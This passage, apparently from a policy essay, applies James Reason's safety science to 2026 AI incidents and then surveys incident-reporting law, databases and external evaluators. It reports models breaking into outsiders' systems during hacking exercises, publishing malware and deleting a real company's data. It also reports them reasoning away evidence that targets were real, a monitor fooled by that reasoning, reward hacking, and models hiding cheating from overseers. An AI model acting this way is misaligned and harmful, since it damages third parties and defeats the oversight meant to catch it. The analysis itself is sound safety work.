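The researchers also replayed the original incident with changes to the notes that Mythos 5 carried forward from its earlier work. They added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With all 16 in the notes, Mythos 5 carried on in all 25 replays, although it usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still carried on in 3 of 25 replays.

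When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. For instance, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as proof that the maintainer was a planted character, though many real programmers use such tools. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that let the task continue. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning.

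### Anthropic changes its account

Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents moved from the system towards the model. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during hacking exercises. It called them closer to operational failures. An outside partner had built the exercises, and the models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In their written reasoning, the models regularly described the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what they believed.

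In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that reading and added a fourth case. The company blamed two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm. It said it should not have relied on a model's own statements to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

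The four cases varied in severity. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in its exercise because their names were nearly identical, then changed and deleted the real company's data. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to abandon it, but the command for doing so failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried seven more times and also broke into a third party's machine. A working stop command might well have prevented that case.

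Anthropic's best evidence of bias came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated that conclusion in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

But other experiments showed how much the conditions mattered. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. These are small, easy changes of the kind Reason recommended, like the rubber wheel in the B-17, though the reminder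 became much less effective within three turns.

In Anthropic's simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In AISI's scenarios, the rates for those two newer models were 1% and 0.3%. Part of the gap comes from what each team counted, since Anthropic included acts such as faking an identity. Anthropic also used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, a model's rate of misconduct clearly varies from one setting to another. In every harmful run, the model had described its surroundings, or at least the people in them, as fake. That was correct, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to the real world.

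### Which of Reason's premises survive?

Reason argued that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. For AI models this is only partly true. Six of the eight models in AISI's test attempted the attack at least occasionally, so replacing one model with another would not reliably have removed the danger. But a gap between 60% and 1% in the same scenarios is too large to ignore. Even if Opus 5 did better only because it recognised the test, the models still differ, though that difference would not protect anybody outside a test. The order of the models also changes with the task. In Anthropic's tests of whether models would cross boundaries during ordinary software work, the older Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%.

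Individual differences are a problem for Reason's view of people too. Marie Bismark and colleagues (2013), in *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints*, found that 3% of Australian doctors accounted for 49% of formal complaints. Some specialties attract more complaints than others, and when complaints are rare, chance alone will concentrate them to some extent, so this does not mean that 3% of doctors cause half the harm. But a doctor's past complaints helped predict new ones, and a hospital that examined only working conditions would miss this.

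Reason's other premise, that nobody can change the human condition, fits AI models much less well. Developers can retrain a model, and every copy of the new version behaves differently. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, Anthropic scored Mythos 5 at about 4 on average and Mythos 5.1 at about 1.6. It also found that adding training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced the bias. Retraining a model is therefore more like redesigning a cockpit than lecturing a pilot. But retraining can also go wrong, as GPT-4o's flattery shows. Anthropic has also not found a definite root cause for the bias in Mythos 5.

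Reason's argument about reporting has a counterpart in AI training. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating. Such penalties can lead models to hide the behaviour, as punishment can lead nurses to hide mistakes. This can happen even if the model fears nothing, because training rewards any behaviour that avoids the penalty, including cheating without mentioning it.

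Reason's division between active failures and latent conditions changes the most, because a model's disposition can be both. Mythos 5's disposition was the immediate cause when the model went after real targets. It was also a latent condition in Reason's sense, because it came from earlier decisions about training and release and did little visible damage until a hard task and an open connection exposed it. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults in documents about earlier models. Its pre-release tests did not reveal how severe the faults had become, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

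One experiment shows directly that training can create such a disposition. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, or earning credit by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on the AI platform Hugging Face, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. The link is less certain for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue, but they had no access to the details of that training and call their evidence indirect.

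Like an explanation that names developers, "the model was reckless" belongs to the person approach only if investigators stop there, without asking what in the training made the model reckless and why the tests before release missed it.

### Containment or good conduct?

Investigators still have to decide what to repair first. AISI answered in its incident report that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries, and AISI (2026) repeated in October that test environments must prevent harm however models behave. The case for this is strong because a barrier works against models whose faults nobody has discovered yet, and testers can't be sure of finding them when some models recognise a test. Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended.

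But that isolation was intended, and it still failed in four separate cases. Anthropic concludes that a model should also behave well when the other layers fail. This matters even more outside the laboratory, where many agents cannot simply be disconnected because they need access to outside systems to be useful.

The two kinds of protection are also less independent than they look. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor, itself an AI model, had accepted Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%. The same fault had produced the harmful act and opened a hole in the defence meant to catch it, much as one short-staffed shift weakens all three checks on a prescription. Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve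 this, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not written about the harm. It would be safer to use one monitor that sees the reasoning and another that sees only the actions.

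## What does Reason's argument require of AI incident reporting?

Reason wanted staff to report their mishaps because an organisation can't fix a condition it doesn't know about. His argument implies that organisations should collect reports of near misses as well as harm, protect the people who report them, trace each event to its latent conditions, and share what they learn. Reason was writing about reporting inside one organisation, but his claim that the same circumstances provoke similar errors matters even more when thousands of companies use the same few AI models.

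In the invented example of prescription checks, if the ward is short-staffed 5% of the time, about 7 errors in 1,000 reach patients and another 15 get past two checkers before the third catches them. Recording these near misses as well gives the ward three times as many cases to learn from. The short-staffed shifts account for 42% of the near misses, which gives the manager a good idea of where to look.

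### What the laws require

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. A separate EU reporting duty covers the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also apply to developers of the most capable models, and Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

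| | EU, Article 73 | EU, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Much the same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | California's definition |
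| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Near misses | No | Only as supporting data | Only the deception clause | Only the deception clause |
| Protection for employees | EU whistleblower law | EU whistleblower law | Certain safety staff | No section of its own |
| Applies from | 2 August 2026 on paper | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

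None of these laws requires companies to report near misses in general. The main exception is California's deception clause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, even if nobody is hurt. This duty applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases a catastrophic risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines of September 2025 call a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard" and reserve "incident" for actual harm, whereas *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, in line with safety science. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI.

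The gap mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Two of the law's four triggers require death or bodily injury, which a break-in at a software platform does not normally cause. By August OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, was asking the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the Governor of California released recommendations to expand incident reporting, but they are not yet law.

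Article 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026, the EU Act's general date of application according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). But earlier that year the European Union had postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so until then it probably applies to very little. Even afterwards, the Act will cover systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly, with an exception for those meant for public authorities. The EU duty on general-purpose models, by contrast, has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

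Protection for reporters is weaker than the table suggests, because these laws make the company the reporter. Reason was thinking of a nurse who admits a mistake, whereas whistleblower laws protect an employee who exposes the employer's wrongdoing. They do little for an engineer who gave an agent too many permissions, noticed in time and wants to warn colleagues. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 also narrowed who qualifies as a whistleblower. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents.

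Article 73 makes the provider responsible for investigating the causes of an incident, assessing the risk and correcting the fault. The provider must not alter the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry until it has told the authorities. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models requires more. According to actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies that sign it must supply the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any connected pattern of near misses. The root cause analysis must explain the model's harmful outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. A company could meet these requirements without mentioning a rushed deadline or an understaffed safety team.

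Little of this information would reach other developers. Under Article 73, reports go to national authorities, who pass them to the Commission, but nobody has to publish the lessons. California will publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined data from 2027. That may reveal a trend, but an engineer at another company could hardly use it to find a similar fault.

### What the press can't see

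Where the law requires no public report, outsiders depend mostly on journalists. So does the AI Incident Database, although aviation's safety databases inspired it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held in March 2025. The database's editors had started tagging official responses from the companies involved, partly to fill in missing technical detail.

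Only 48 incidents had a tagged response, and most of the tags did not fit the editors' definition. Of 163 tagged reports, just five were statements that a developer or user of the AI had volunteered. (The paper also gives the total as 64, but its finding that 97% fell short is consistent only with 163.) The others recorded the reactions of victims and legislators, or comments companies made when asked, which often blamed a third party or the user. For example, after a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said customers could tailor the model themselves. Even the five volunteered statements promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned.

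Incidents were not more likely to get a response when it was clear who was responsible, either. The same organisation had built and deployed the AI in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Richards and colleagues warn that the database reflects what newspapers find surprising and what a few prolific volunteers submit, so these figures do not describe AI failures in general.

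A reporter can usually find out what happened and who was hurt. Latent conditions are much harder to discover because they lie in permission settings, staffing decisions and old test results, which no company has to show a journalist. Most of what the public knows about the conditions behind Amazon's Kiro disruption came from employees who talked to a newspaper. Near misses are even harder to discover because they are rarely news. Richards and colleagues point to the Uber crash as an unusual case. Macrae could identify 24 sources of risk in it because official investigators had published what they found inside the company.

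### Air crash investigators as a model

Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, calls for AI investigators modelled on air crash investigators, known as "tin kickers". Britain has had a permanent body of air crash investigators since 1915. They study the whole system, from the machine to its regulator, and do not assign blame or liability. They work openly with everyone involved but keep control of their findings. Macrae contrasts them with the Blade Runners of science fiction, who secretly hunt down and destroy rogue machines. He sees the same habits in real responses to AI failures, such as blaming the human operator.

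Macrae's own examples also show that investigators depend on companies to act on their recommendations. Tesla did not acknowledge the recommendations that federal investigators made after a fatal crash in 2016. Uber responded to the Arizona investigation by promising a safety management system within five years. Macrae takes these as reasons to start building investigative institutions early. They are also reasons to pair investigators with a regulator who can make companies act.

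Aviation also protects the people who report. European rules require pilots, controllers and mechanics to report events that endangered an aircraft or could have done so. Employers may not punish them for what they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. Chatzipanagiotis, who also draws on aviation, proposes separating incident reporting from liability under the EU AI Act. The Commission has taken a small step towards this by stating that a report about a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. actlegal doubts whether this will hold in practice. Even if it does, it is weaker than aviation's protection, because it does not stop anyone from using the report's contents against the company.

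### Who pays for protection?

Keeping incident reports out of court might hurt victims. Someone injured by an AI system usually has no access to its logs, so the company's report may be the best evidence available. American law on transportation accidents offers a compromise. In lawsuits for damages, courts may not admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, which contain its conclusions about the cause, but they can admit its investigators' factual reports. The Board can therefore speak freely about causes, and victims can still sue. The equivalent for AI would be to protect a company's analysis of what went wrong while letting courts examine the logs and the model.

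Companies could also abuse the protection by reporting a fault mainly to keep it out of court. Reason's argument is weaker for companies than for nurses, because a company has lawyers and an income, and where reporting is compulsory, the authorities can fine it for failing to report. The threat of a fine works reasonably well for serious harm, which outsiders tend to notice, but badly for near misses, because a regulator seldom learns that one went unreported. The case for protection is therefore strongest for near misses, and there is less reason to shield a company whose product has already hurt someone.

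Hospitals' decades of experience with incident reporting are not encouraging. The inspector general of the US health department found in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) that these systems had recorded only about 14% of the harm to Medicare patients. Staff did not think they had to report most of the missing events, so fear was not the main explanation. This counts against Reason to some extent, because it means that removing blame would not be enough and that staff also need to know what to report.

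Collecting more reports isn't enough either. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Macrae complained that healthcare had copied aviation's habit of gathering reports but had neglected the investigation that makes them useful. He also warned that the number of reports reflects people's willingness to report more than how often things go wrong. In *From Blame to Learning* (2025), De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues write that hospital reviews often produce formulaic reports that call for "more training" and change nothing. De Micco and colleagues favour fewer, deeper investigations. In Tuscany, one such inquiry traced a cluster of prescribing errors to badly designed software and poor communication at handovers, and the health service changed both. The paper reports that patients became measurably safer, but gives no figures.

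AI companies could easily repeat the hospitals' mistake on a larger scale. Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitors already raise more alerts than people can easily check. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, not monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. A law that required reports of every near miss from every agent would overwhelm the regulator. It would be more useful to require reports only of near misses in which every defence but the last failed, and to pay for enough investigators to study some of them properly.

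### The lawsuit and the dismissals

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Two days later the governor released the recommendations to expand incident reporting, so the state asked AI companies to disclose more in the same week that it took one of them to court over an incident.

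The two actions are compatible up to a point. The suit targets the company, not an engineer, and OpenAI could not have hidden an attack on another company anyway. But the word "foreseeable" creates a problem for near-miss reporting, because a company's own records of earlier close calls are some of the clearest evidence that it could have foreseen an accident. A company that expects such lawsuits has a reason not to keep those records, let alone send them to the state. Protecting the records from use in lawsuits would remove that reason, but it could also prevent a court from learning that the company had ignored several warnings. The court could still ask what safeguards the company had in place, but that would only partly solve the problem.

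The dismissals are closer to Reason's original worry because they concern individual employees. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. One, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

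Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company does need rules about confidential information, and a just culture allows discipline when someone knowingly breaks a clear and workable rule. But what colleagues conclude from the case matters as much as who was right. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. If staff can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, cautious staff will talk to evaluators less. SB 53 might not have helped here, because it protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to METR.

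### Evaluators inside the companies

Both leading American developers have since given outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with four organisations, including METR. These organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

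This access goes well beyond what journalists get. Someone who works inside a company can see rejected warnings, rushed schedules and near misses that never became public, all of which the AI Incident Database lacks. But the comparison with bank examiners is generous, because examiners get their access from the law, as air crash investigators do, and a bank can't choose who inspects it. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms, and other developers can decline to sign such agreements.
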